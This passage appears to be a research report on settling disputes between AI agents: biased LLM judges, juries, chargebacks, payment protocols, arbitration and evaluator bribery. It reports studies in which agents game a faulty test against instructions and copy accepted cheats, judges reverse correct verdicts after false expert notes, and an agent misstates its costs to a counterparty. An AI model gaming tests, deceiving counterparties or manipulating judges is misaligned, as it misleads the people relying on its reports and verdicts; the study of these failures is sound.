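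Other results fit this explanation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, so the selections carried no trace of a writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found no strong preference for models from the judge's own family. The bias may therefore be small when a judge assesses a set of labels and larger when it assesses a written report.

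Even a moderate bias can make bad work more profitable for a provider than honest work. Suppose an evaluator's two error rates are both 15%, which makes honest work clearly more profitable. If the evaluator is twice as likely to pass bad work from its own model family, *b* rises to 30% for providers using those models. The price multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*) is then 55, less than the cost of 60. A provider that knows which model the evaluator uses can switch to the same one to benefit from the bias.

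### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to let several models vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Awuni and colleagues compared different panels with a balanced one and found that the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

Voting helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues paired Qwen3.5 9B with Google's Gemma 4 E4B and required both to approve an answer. Qwen had approved 19 poor answers. Gemma rejected none of them, approving 17 and giving no usable vote on the other two. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, and deciding by majority raised the number of poor answers approved from 17 to 34.

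A large panel of judges can be little better than a small one if the judges' errors are correlated. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average vote of *n* judges has the same variance as the average vote of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, five judges are equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to about 3.3. Adding more judges never raises this number above 1/ρ.

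*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Their method measures how far a known bias moves a judge's scores, then compresses the scores and adds random noise until the bias is unlikely to shift them by more than a set amount. The guarantee does not cover an unmeasured bias that has a larger effect.

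### Judges that can inspect the work

An AI judge with tools can open the database, run the code and look at the files instead of relying on the provider's description. Yet Brown, Pahwa and colleagues reported in *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) that a single false sentence often overrode the evidence from these checks.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges on five sets of tasks, including database changes and software repairs, where programs could establish the true result. Each judge first assessed a task three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process with a note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the tasks. Even a casual remark from someone who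 admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 10%.

In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because the supposed expert had failed it. In 67–75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models likewise investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. They were also more likely to defer in runs where they had investigated for longer. The two open-weight models more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence.

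On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to persuade a judge to fail good work than to pass bad work. This especially endangers honest providers, because the client usually writes the job description that the judge reads. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good work and wrongly approves 10% of bad work, and a misleading note reverses 40% of its correct approvals. Then *a*, the share of good work it rejects, rises to 46%, and an honest provider with a cost of 60 loses an average of 6 on each job.

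Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best was a one-line instruction to distrust earlier reviews, which cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the instruction also reduced helpful corrections. Without it, the notes led the judge to correct 30% of the verdicts it would otherwise have got wrong, compared with only 12% with it. The researchers knew what kind of note to guard against, so a general defence would probably do worse.

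Providers can also influence a judge through the submission itself, which may contain text meant to sway the verdict or be needlessly long. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the rankings. Evaluators can reduce this risk by treating everything in a submission as material to check and never as instructions.

### Juries of token holders

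When no program can check the work and neither side trusts the other's choice of judge, the parties can turn to a jury of strangers. Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, is the best-known example. It works as follows:

1. People who want to serve deposit the service's own tokens as a stake. A program draws jurors at random, and each person's chance is proportional to their stake. As Sun and colleagues point out, nobody improves their chances by dividing a stake among Sybil identities.
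2. The jurors read the evidence and vote for one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as paying the provider or refunding the client.
3. Jurors who voted for the winning outcome share the fees, along with tokens taken from those who voted against it.
4. A party that loses can pay for an appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one. The final ruling decides which jurors from the earlier rounds gain or lose.

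Paying jurors who vote with the majority can encourage honest voting when nobody can observe whether a juror is honest. If jurors expect one another to examine the evidence and vote for what they find, each does best by doing the same. For example, when a provider submits an empty file, every juror can see that it is empty and expect the others to see it too.

But the rewards depend only on agreement, so a juror who wants to earn them should vote for whatever the others are likely to choose. Suppose a dataset has errors that take an hour to find, and 80% of jurors skim the evidence and approve. On a jury of three, a juror who finds the errors and votes for a refund has a 36% chance of being in the majority, because at least one of the other two must also vote for a refund. Voting to pay the provider raises that chance to 96%. Careful jurors therefore lose money by reporting what they found,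 even if nobody has been bribed, and have little reason to spend an hour looking for errors.

Appeals help if a larger jury is likely to look more carefully, because first-round jurors then gain by predicting its ruling. But appeals are expensive for small jobs. If each juror earns 5, the first three cost 15, an appeal to seven costs 35 and a further appeal to 15 costs 75. The total of 125 is more than the price of the dataset.

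Jurors can also ask a language model how to vote. If most of them use the same one, their votes will be almost perfectly correlated and the jury will be little more reliable than a single AI judge. The rewards would encourage this, since jurors who use the most popular model are likely to vote with the majority.

### How accepted cheating spreads

The accuracy condition treats each job separately, but a bad verdict can also affect later jobs if other agents learn what passed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. They could submit honest code or report the fault, but their instructions forbade code designed to get past the test.

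Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also copied accepted cheats, though at different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

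Vaid then varied how the record described the same cheat. When a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they can learn how to get past the test even from a rejected one.

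Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But no agent cheated when these networks moved on to a second problem.

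The experiments involved no money, and the agents worked in teams with a shared record. Independent providers usually see less of each other's work. The public record of an ERC-8183 job does not include the submitted file, so a rival might learn that a submission passed but not how it passed. The danger is greater in a marketplace that displays accepted work as samples, or where one company's agents share memory.

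The timing of a correction also mattered. When an honest agent warned the others about the faulty test, 20% still copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. In escrow, the evaluator would have to run those tests before releasing the 100.

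## Platforms, card networks, arbitration bodies and the law

An escrow contract that pays out on a wrong verdict cannot take the money back. Banks, card networks and courts can correct a mistake after the payment. They can also act against the person behind an agent, even if that person creates a new key.

A network that closes the accounts of cheats also changes the earlier calculation about repeated dealing. In that calculation, a client had reason to pay only if the chance of another job with the same provider was at least two thirds. If a client loses its account for cheating one provider, the relevant chance is that it will need another job from anyone on the network, which is close to one for a busy agent. The threat fails if the owner can open another account, but banks make that harder by checking their customers' identities.

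### A disputed purchase by card

Suppose the client's agent pays the 100 by card, and its owner later complains that the dataset never arrived. The complaint then becomes a chargeback:

1. The owner complains to the issuer, the bank that issued the card. US law gives holders of consumer credit cards 60 days from the first statement that shows the error. The card networks generally allow 120 days for complaints about missing or misdescribed goods.
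2. The issuer usually credits the owner with 100 and claims the money from the provider's bank, which takes it from the provider.
3. The provider accepts the loss or sends evidence before the network's deadline, such as a record that the client downloaded the file.
4. The issuer weighs the evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can make a final ruling.

US law requires a credit card issuer to resolve a consumer's billing error claim within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. If the merchant has disappeared, its bank bears the loss. Banks therefore have a reason to vet merchants, and some hold back part of a new merchant's receipts.

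A download record doesn't help if the owner complains that the agent had no permission to buy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first, then passes the loss to the merchant unless the merchant can prove proper authorisation. It is still unclear how a merchant can prove this when software started the payment. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its owner told it only to find one. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's developer has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

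Who pays for an agent's mistake depends on the card. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, a vendor's guide, the merchant normally bears the loss unless it wins the dispute or used a secure login method that shifts fraud losses to the issuer. Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does. Fortune (2026) reports that American Express has promised to protect cardholders from the errors of agents it has verified, but Chargeflow found no statement of how American Express will treat the merchant. If an agent orders two datasets instead of one, its owner may have to pay for both with a Visa card but not with an American Express card.

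TinyFish, another software vendor, found no category for agents' mistakes in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no place in the dispute file for the instructions the owner gave the agent. The owner has to present the mistake as an unauthorised purchase or as goods that did not match their description.

*Chargebacks* (2026), which Mastercard sponsored and the research firm Javelin wrote, puts the value of transactions charged back in 2025 at $34 billion. Merchants reported paying an average of $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs for each chargeback. The total of 128 is more than the price of the dataset. An honest provider earns 40 on an undisputed job but loses 188 on a lost chargeback, including the 60 it spent on the work, so it loses money overall if clients reverse more than about 17.5% of its payments. If contesting a claim costs 82 and succeeds half the time,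 it is worthwhile only for claims above 164.

Cardholders win nine out of ten disputes. Many of them have a genuine complaint, but such a high success rate could also tempt a dishonest client. If false claims succeeded as often, a client that received a good dataset could expect to gain 140 by disputing the payment, compared with 50 by leaving it alone. Card companies call these false claims friendly fraud. Closing the accounts of serial offenders would deter it, but 20% of the financial institutions surveyed do not track how many transactions each customer disputes. Agents that can file claims on their own would probably make the problem worse, because a false claim would no longer take any of the owner's time.

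### Google's signed records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, tries to supply the missing evidence of permission. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that further work on the standard will take place in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body.

The protocol creates two kinds of signed permission, which it calls mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. When the owner is absent, a purchase works as follows, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

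1. The client's agent drafts limits, such as "one labelled dataset, at most 110". The owner approves them on a screen that ordinary code controls, so a language model cannot alter what the owner sees. These open mandates name the agent's cryptographic key and should expire quickly.
2. The provider sends a signed offer of the dataset for 100.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase with its own key. A hash ties them to the provider's offer.
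4. The provider checks that the offer falls within the owner's limits. The company that supplies the card details separately checks the payment.
5. Each side returns a signed receipt.

In a dispute, anyone who holds the records can recompute the hashes and confirm that the offer, the permissions and the receipts belong together. If they do, the provider can prove that the owner approved limits covering the purchase. In the shirt example, the agent would have had no permission to show, and a retailer following the protocol would have refused the order.

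The records are only as useful as the limits the owner approved. If the agent turns "find a shirt" into "buy a shirt" and the owner approves without reading, the records will show a valid purchase. They also don't show whether the provider performed, because the Checkout Receipt confirms only that the provider accepted the order.

AP2 also doesn't allocate the loss. It is meant to give the card networks evidence they can use to set their own liability rules. The specification leaves out how a dispute should proceed, how long companies must keep the records and how the parties can retrieve them. It also leaves out what happens when one shopping agent passes its permission to another, so it would not cover a client's agent that delegates the purchase to a specialist.

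The AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. As Fortune points out, it would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the agent's records to those of the retailer and the payment service.

### Payments between agents on Mastercard's network

On June 10, 2026, Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for payments between agents. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece. In Mastercard's own example, a logistics agent pays for freight, loading-bay access and temperature data as a shipment moves.

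Every agent on the service has a credential that other participants can recognise, and software enforces spending limits set by the agent's owner. Payments can be fractions of a cent and can move by card, bank account or stablecoin. Mastercard promises guaranteed settlement, which would protect the provider against nonpayment. The client could still pay and receive nothing, and the announcement describes no procedure for disputes. A chargeback that costs the merchant 128 is impractical for a one-cent payment, so in practice the spending limit caps the client's loss.

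More than 30 companies joined at the launch, including Coinbase, Stripe and Cloudflare, but Mastercard was still working with them to choose the first uses and agree on common rules. Chargebacks911 has warned that the card networks have started agent payments without building systems to settle the resulting disputes, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the gaps in the published rules support it.

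### Arbitration for agents

Parties that want a binding ruling without going to court can agree in advance on an arbitrator, but two AI agents that accept each other's terms in a second may leave no reliable record of their agreement. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, and the software company Integra Ledger released the Legal Context Protocol to create such a record. Google, IBM and Circle were among its founding contributors.

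A provider that uses the Legal Context Protocol publishes a small file that points to its terms, at a standard address on its website. Before paying, the client's agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a hash. The hash goes into the payment record, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either can recompute the hash to prove which version applied. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* notes that this makes an agreement provable but not enforceable.

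The Legal Context Protocol has four levels. At the first, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead has implicitly accepted them. The second adds the hash, and the third adds a digital signature. According to the protocol's *Level 4*, the fourth can connect a deal to escrow or an arbitration service and name the rules and jurisdiction for a dispute. *Level 4* acknowledges that settling disputes afterwards is uneconomic for large numbers of small payments. For those, it suggests that a program compare what was delivered with what was promised before payment is made, which again requires an accurate evaluator. The specification and sample code are available, but that doesn't show how many agents use them.

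The AAA also launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, so a dispute over a dataset would not qualify. Both parties must agree to use it. The software summarises each side's claims and evidence, lets the parties correct the summaries, then analyses the issues and drafts an award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a human arbitrator always makes the decision and issues the award.

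The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and resolves cases 20–25% faster. These figures do not come from a record of completed cases. The AAA was already advertising savings of more than 35% in October 2025, before the launch (American Arbitration Association, 2025), and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026. The AAA also told Bloomberg that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of at least 40%, which does not match the 20–25% it advertises.

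Removing the human would save more time but could make the award unenforceable. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz doubts that US arbitration law covers an award that no person has approved. But courts must enforce arbitration agreements as written, and the parties may have agreed to a machine arbitrator. US courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first case on the subject, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute, but the federal court dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction without settling the issue. The California Senate voted in January 2026 to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports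 that an award has already been set aside in Canada because of excessive reliance on AI.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, has a plan closer to the dataset job. In an October interview, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a system on the company's Arc blockchain in which AI jurors or arbitrators, alongside human ones, would review an agent's disputed work and decide whether to release the payment. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) notes that he did not present it as a working service. He mentioned stakes as a safeguard, but the article gives no fees, time limits or rules for choosing between the AI and human arbitrators.

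### The person behind the contract

An AI agent is not a legal person under US law, so responsibility for its deals falls on someone else. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), drawing on a law firm's analysis, lists the user, the developer and the platform operator as candidates.

A contract between two AI agents is usually valid. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 text that every US state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The law treats the program as its user's tool, so if an agent agrees to pay 100, its user owes 100. The act lets people undo some mistakes, such as typing 11 instead of 1, if they were dealing with a program that gave them no chance to correct the error. This provision doesn't cover mistakes made by a person's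 own agent.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as it stands or adapt. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It also offers countries a rule that the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. If a provider usually charges 100 for the dataset and the client's agent offers 1,000 because it misplaced a decimal point, the provider probably could not hold the client to that offer, though it probably could hold the client to an offer of 120.

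*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, shows how hard it is to apply the traditional law of mistake to programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 a fault stopped Quoine's pricing program, leaving few orders on the exchange. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software then closed other customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

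Under the law of mistake, a contract may fail if one side knew that the other was mistaken about its terms. But no human on either side knew of the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that such programs do only what they are programmed to do, so what mattered was what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not set the fallback price to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood. Quoine had also told its customers that completed orders were irreversible, so it broke its own contract by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

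The majority's approach fits a language model poorly, because no programmer chose the model's response to a particular offer. A court could look instead at what the owner knew, or at the agent's logged reasoning. In the negotiation described earlier, Claude claimed that an offer was below its cost, but its private reasoning for the same turn contained the true profit. A similar log might help to prove that an agent recognised the other side's mistake and took advantage of it, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat this as the owner's knowledge.

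### Mediators that hold cartels together

The mechanisms that protect an honest exchange can also protect an agreement to raise prices. Suppose two providers can each make the dataset for 60. If they compete, the price falls to about 60 and the client keeps nearly all of the 90 at stake. If both ask for 140 and the client picks one at random, each provider earns 40 on average. But either could ask for 139, get the job every time and earn 79, and this temptation often breaks up cartels.

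A mediator can remove the providers' incentive to undercut each other. It announces that it will ask for 140 on behalf of both providers if both delegate to it, and for 60 on behalf of a provider that delegates alone. A provider that stays out can then no longer profit by undercutting the other, so both do best by delegating. The client's gain falls from about 90 to 10. A smart contract could do the same by taking a deposit of 40 from each provider and confiscating it from any provider that asks for less than 140, because undercutting earns only 39 more than complying.

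In the theory of mediators, this is a success because the mediator got providers in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. The result leaves out the client's loss because the client is not one of the players. A mediator that maximises the total payoff of those who delegate to it will therefore help a cartel as readily as a fair exchange, unless its designers count the effect on outsiders.

Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so conventional cartels have to police themselves. A program that holds the members' deposits can enforce such an agreement without a court, whether the members are sellers or buyers. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that, told to find the lowest price, agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. The company that deployed it could face an antitrust case and a separate dispute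 with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

The mediator's operator can also be liable. In 2015, the EU's highest court upheld two fines of 174,000 euros each against AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped cartels in markets where it did not itself trade. It had organised the producers' meetings, supplied them with sales data and offered to mediate their disputes. Anyone who runs a pricing mediator for competing agents would risk similar treatment. If a blockchain contract has no operator, the authorities would have to identify and pursue the owners of the agents that use it.

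### Institutions and code compared

| | Card chargeback | AAA arbitration on documents | Escrow in a smart contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a dispute | $128 for the merchant on average | Fees for the case and the arbitrator | The evaluator's fee and transaction fees |
| Time | Up to 90 days for a billing error under US law | 60–75 days, or 30–45 with AI according to the AAA | By the job's deadline |
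| Can it reverse a payment? | Yes | It can order repayment | Not once the contract has paid |
| Reach across borders | Wherever both sides' banks belong to the network | More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign awards | Anywhere, but only over money in the contract |

Code is faster and cheaper than an institution, and it doesn't require identifying the agents' owners. It is therefore better suited to small deals between strangers, as long as a program can check the work. An institution is worth its cost when the sum is large or a person must judge the evidence.

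Reversible payments also create a financial risk for providers. If clients have 120 days to dispute a payment, a provider that completes one job a day at a price of 100 could have to return up to 12,000 in receipts at any time. Banks can extend credit to an established business in this position, but a newly created agent with no history would have to wait for its money or pay somebody else to take on the risk.

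The parties can combine escrow for the payment with an arbitration clause for cases the evaluator gets wrong. The arbitrator could not make a completed contract return the 100, but could order the other agent's owner to repay it. To collect, the winner would need to know the owner's name and a country where the owner has assets. A cryptographic key does not reveal either, so somebody has to verify the owner's identity before the deal.

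## How mediators and evaluators are captured

The protections described so far work only if the third party follows its rules. An evaluator that judges datasets perfectly can still sell its verdict, and a platform that holds the payment can keep it. A mediator, evaluator or platform is captured when one side of the deal, an outside interest or its own operator controls it.

### Five routes

Mao and colleagues describe four ways to corrupt an evaluator, listed first in the table. The fifth has the longest record.

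| Route | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | A party secretly pays the evaluator for a false verdict | Argued |
| Shared control | The provider or the client secretly runs the evaluator | Argued |
| Sybil identities | An attacker fills the pool from which a platform picks evaluators | Argued for evaluators, measured among reviewers |
| Substitution | An attacker interferes with the assignment and inserts its own evaluator | Argued |
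| Dishonest operator | The platform takes the money or bends its rules | Observed repeatedly in other markets |

Mao and colleagues give no documented case of the first four. They class the path from collusion to stolen escrow among the more speculative of their 12 attacks, and the two works they list as direct support describe escrow systems, not thefts. But a successful attack might go unnoticed, because an ERC-8183 record looks the same whether the approved work was good or worthless.

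A participant in the forum discussion of ERC-8183 describes a provider that runs the evaluator from a second address. The provider submits an empty file, approves it as evaluator and earns 100 instead of 40, and the blockchain records a normal completed job. Since the client names the evaluator, the provider must first get that evaluator chosen, for example by having it judge other people's jobs honestly for a while. A contract can check that the two addresses differ, but not that different people control them. A client that acts as its own evaluator can also cheat, by rejecting a good dataset without having to bribe anyone.

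An attacker can substitute a different evaluator when one transaction creates the job and another assigns the evaluator. Pending transactions on many blockchains are public, so the attacker can see the assignment before it is processed and pay a higher fee to get its own transaction processed first. ERC-8183 avoids this by fixing the evaluator when the client creates the job.

### The price of a false verdict

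Suppose an evaluator has a stake *S*, and its future business is worth *V* to it. Someone offers it a bribe *B* for a false verdict. The market finds out with probability *q*, and the evaluator then loses both the stake and the business.

1. By staying honest, the evaluator keeps *S* + *V*.
2. By taking the bribe, it can expect *B* + (1 − *q*)(*S* + *V*).
3. It therefore stays honest if *B* is less than *q*(*S* + *V*).

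A client that has received a good dataset ends with 50 if the evaluator approves it and 150 if the evaluator rejects it, so it would pay up to 100 for a rejection. A provider that has submitted an empty file would also pay up to 100 for an approval. To deter a bribe of 100, *S* + *V* must exceed 200, twice the price of the job, if the chance of detection *q* is one half. If *q* is 5%, *S* + *V* must exceed 2,000. Detection is least likely when the quality of the work is a matter of opinion, because an honest evaluator might have reached the same verdict by mistake.

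The evaluator can also demand money for an honest verdict. A provider that has already spent 60 on the dataset would pay up to 100 to avoid a rejection, although it loses money on the job if it pays more than 40. A provider that expects such a demand will not start the work.

An evaluator with a new identity has no future business to lose. Sun and colleagues point out that if it also has no stake, bribing it may cost almost nothing, however much money the escrow holds. An evaluator that makes a profit of 5 per job needs 40 future jobs at risk before *V* reaches 200.

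A stake gives much less protection when it covers many jobs at once. Suppose an evaluator with a stake of 200 and no other business to lose has ten open jobs, each worth a bribe of up to 100. If it sells all ten verdicts, it can collect up to 1,000 and lose only its stake of 200, so even certain detection would not deter it. Once it has decided to sell one verdict, selling the other nine adds little risk. The stake therefore protects none of the jobs, although it would be large enough to protect any one of them if detection were certain. To avoid this, the contract has to lock a separate stake for each job.

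Sun and colleagues extend the condition to panels. If a false approval takes *t* votes, and each member who votes falsely loses a stake *b* with probability at least *q*, then *b* must exceed the attacker's gain divided by *tq*. For example, if approval takes two of three votes, the attacker gains 100 and *q* is one half, each member needs a stake of more than 100. The panel then locks up more than 300 in total, compared with 200 for a single evaluator. The result assumes that bribed members pay the penalty even when the attack fails, and that honest members always reject bad work.

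An attacker can also fool the judges instead of paying them. Sun and colleagues show that, however large the stakes, an attack need not cost more than it takes to make the judges share a mistake. That can cost little, as with the false expert notes that Brown and colleagues tested. A judge that believes such a note has no reason to think its stake is at risk.

### Buying a jury

Bribing a jury can cost the briber nothing if jurors are paid for agreeing with the majority. The computer scientist Andrew Miller devised such an attack, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published it in 2015 as the P + epsilon attack. Suppose each juror earns 5 for voting with the majority and otherwise loses 10 of its stake. A client that received a good dataset wants a refund anyway, so it promises 16 to every juror that votes for the refund, but only if the majority votes against it. If the refund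 loses, a juror that voted for it gains 6 after losing its 10, while a juror that voted against it earns 5. If the refund wins, a juror that voted for it earns 5, and one that voted against it loses 10. Each juror therefore does better by voting for the refund, however the others vote. If they all do, the refund wins and the client owes no bribes.

| A juror's vote | Most others vote to pay the provider | Most others vote for a refund |
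|---|---|---|
| Pay the provider | 5 | −10 |
| Refund, without the bribe | −10 | 5 |
| Refund, with the bribe | 6 | 5 |

With the bribe on offer, voting for the refund is each juror's dominant strategy. If they all vote that way, the refund wins and the client owes nothing. Each juror earns 5, the same as if all had voted honestly, so they have no financial reason to resist together.

The jurors have to believe the promise, but a smart contract that holds the bribe money can make it binding. Without appeals, a jury of three rejects the refund only if at most one juror votes for it, so the client risks only one bribe of 16. Appeals increase that risk if the bribe depends on the final ruling. Suppose the case goes through juries of three, seven and 15. If the first two vote unanimously for the refund and the last rejects it by eight votes to seven, the client owes 17 bribes, or 272. The provider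 can also make a counteroffer, but an honest party then has to put money at risk to get the right verdict.

### The disputed vote at UMA

On Polymarket, people bet on events, and a service called UMA supplies the results. Anyone can propose a result by depositing $750. Fortune (2024) reported that others had two hours to challenge a proposed result with their own deposit, and that holders of UMA's tokens could vote on disputed results.

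In March 2025, a prediction market held 7 million dollars in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reports that the odds of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although the two sides had reached no official agreement. The market paid out on "yes".

Suspicion fell on large token holders. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats an allegation that one holder cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, through three wallets. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* instead names an account with about 1.3 million tokens. Neither holding was a majority, but a holder with 25% of the votes needs only a third of the remaining votes to win. UMA also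 penalises voters who end up in the minority, which gives the others a reason to join the side they expect to win.

The second report also notes that nobody appears to have made a large profit, and UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack. The case shows that a concentrated vote can trigger a wrong or at least premature payment, but not that anyone bought the result. The losing bettors had no further remedy. Polymarket acknowledged that the result had gone against its users' expectations but did not refund them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

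### Reputation as the safeguard

If an evaluator has no stake, only the value of its future business, *V*, can deter it from taking a bribe. This works only if a bad record drives clients away and a good record is hard to fake. Xiong and colleagues tested the second condition on the public reviews that agents receive under ERC-8004, using data up to May 2026. The reviews concern agents in general rather than evaluators, but evaluators that rely on the same registry would be equally exposed to fake reviews.

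| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reviews they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after cleaning | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers flagged groups of reviewers whose first funds came from the same account, either directly or through other reviewers. Shared funding does not prove common control, because a platform that pays its users' first transaction fees could leave the same pattern. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

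The registry stops an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the owner can still do so from a new wallet. A single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 on all three blockchains. Ratings also have almost no upper or lower limit. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, which was 259 times the cost of a fake review.

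Between 98.7% and 100% of the reviews had no proof of payment or link to a task. Removing the flagged reviews left most rated agents on BNB Chain and Base with no score. For agents that still had some reviews, the flagged reviews had typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether the manipulation led anyone to lose money.

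Recommended defenses include using the median rating instead of the average, capping the weight of each reviewer or funder, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. A median prevents one extreme rating from deciding the score, but it doesn't stop an attacker that can afford to write half the reviews. Requiring proof of payment makes a fake review more expensive, though perhaps not by much. An owner that controls both the client and the provider can pay itself 100 for an imaginary job and lose only the platform's fee, so at a 5% fee the review costs 5. If the platform charges nothing, the review costs little more than the transaction fees.

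### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

Even genuine reviews may not deter an agent from stealing if it can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its rating rises and its record grows longer. In each period, it can work honestly for a fee or steal part of what clients have entrusted to it and restart with almost no reputation. A better reputation gives the agent more future income to lose, but also more money to steal.

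When reputation changes slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive to the agent if θ, the share of its business that it can steal, is greater than the value of collecting its fee forever. That value is *f*/(1 − β), where *f* is the fee as a share of the agent's business and β is the weight the agent gives to income one period later. In the paper's numerical examples, the agent can steal 70% and earns a fee of 6%. If β is 0.95, the lifetime fees are worth 120% of one period's business, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. If β is 0.9, they are worth only 60%, so a better reputation makes it more attractive.

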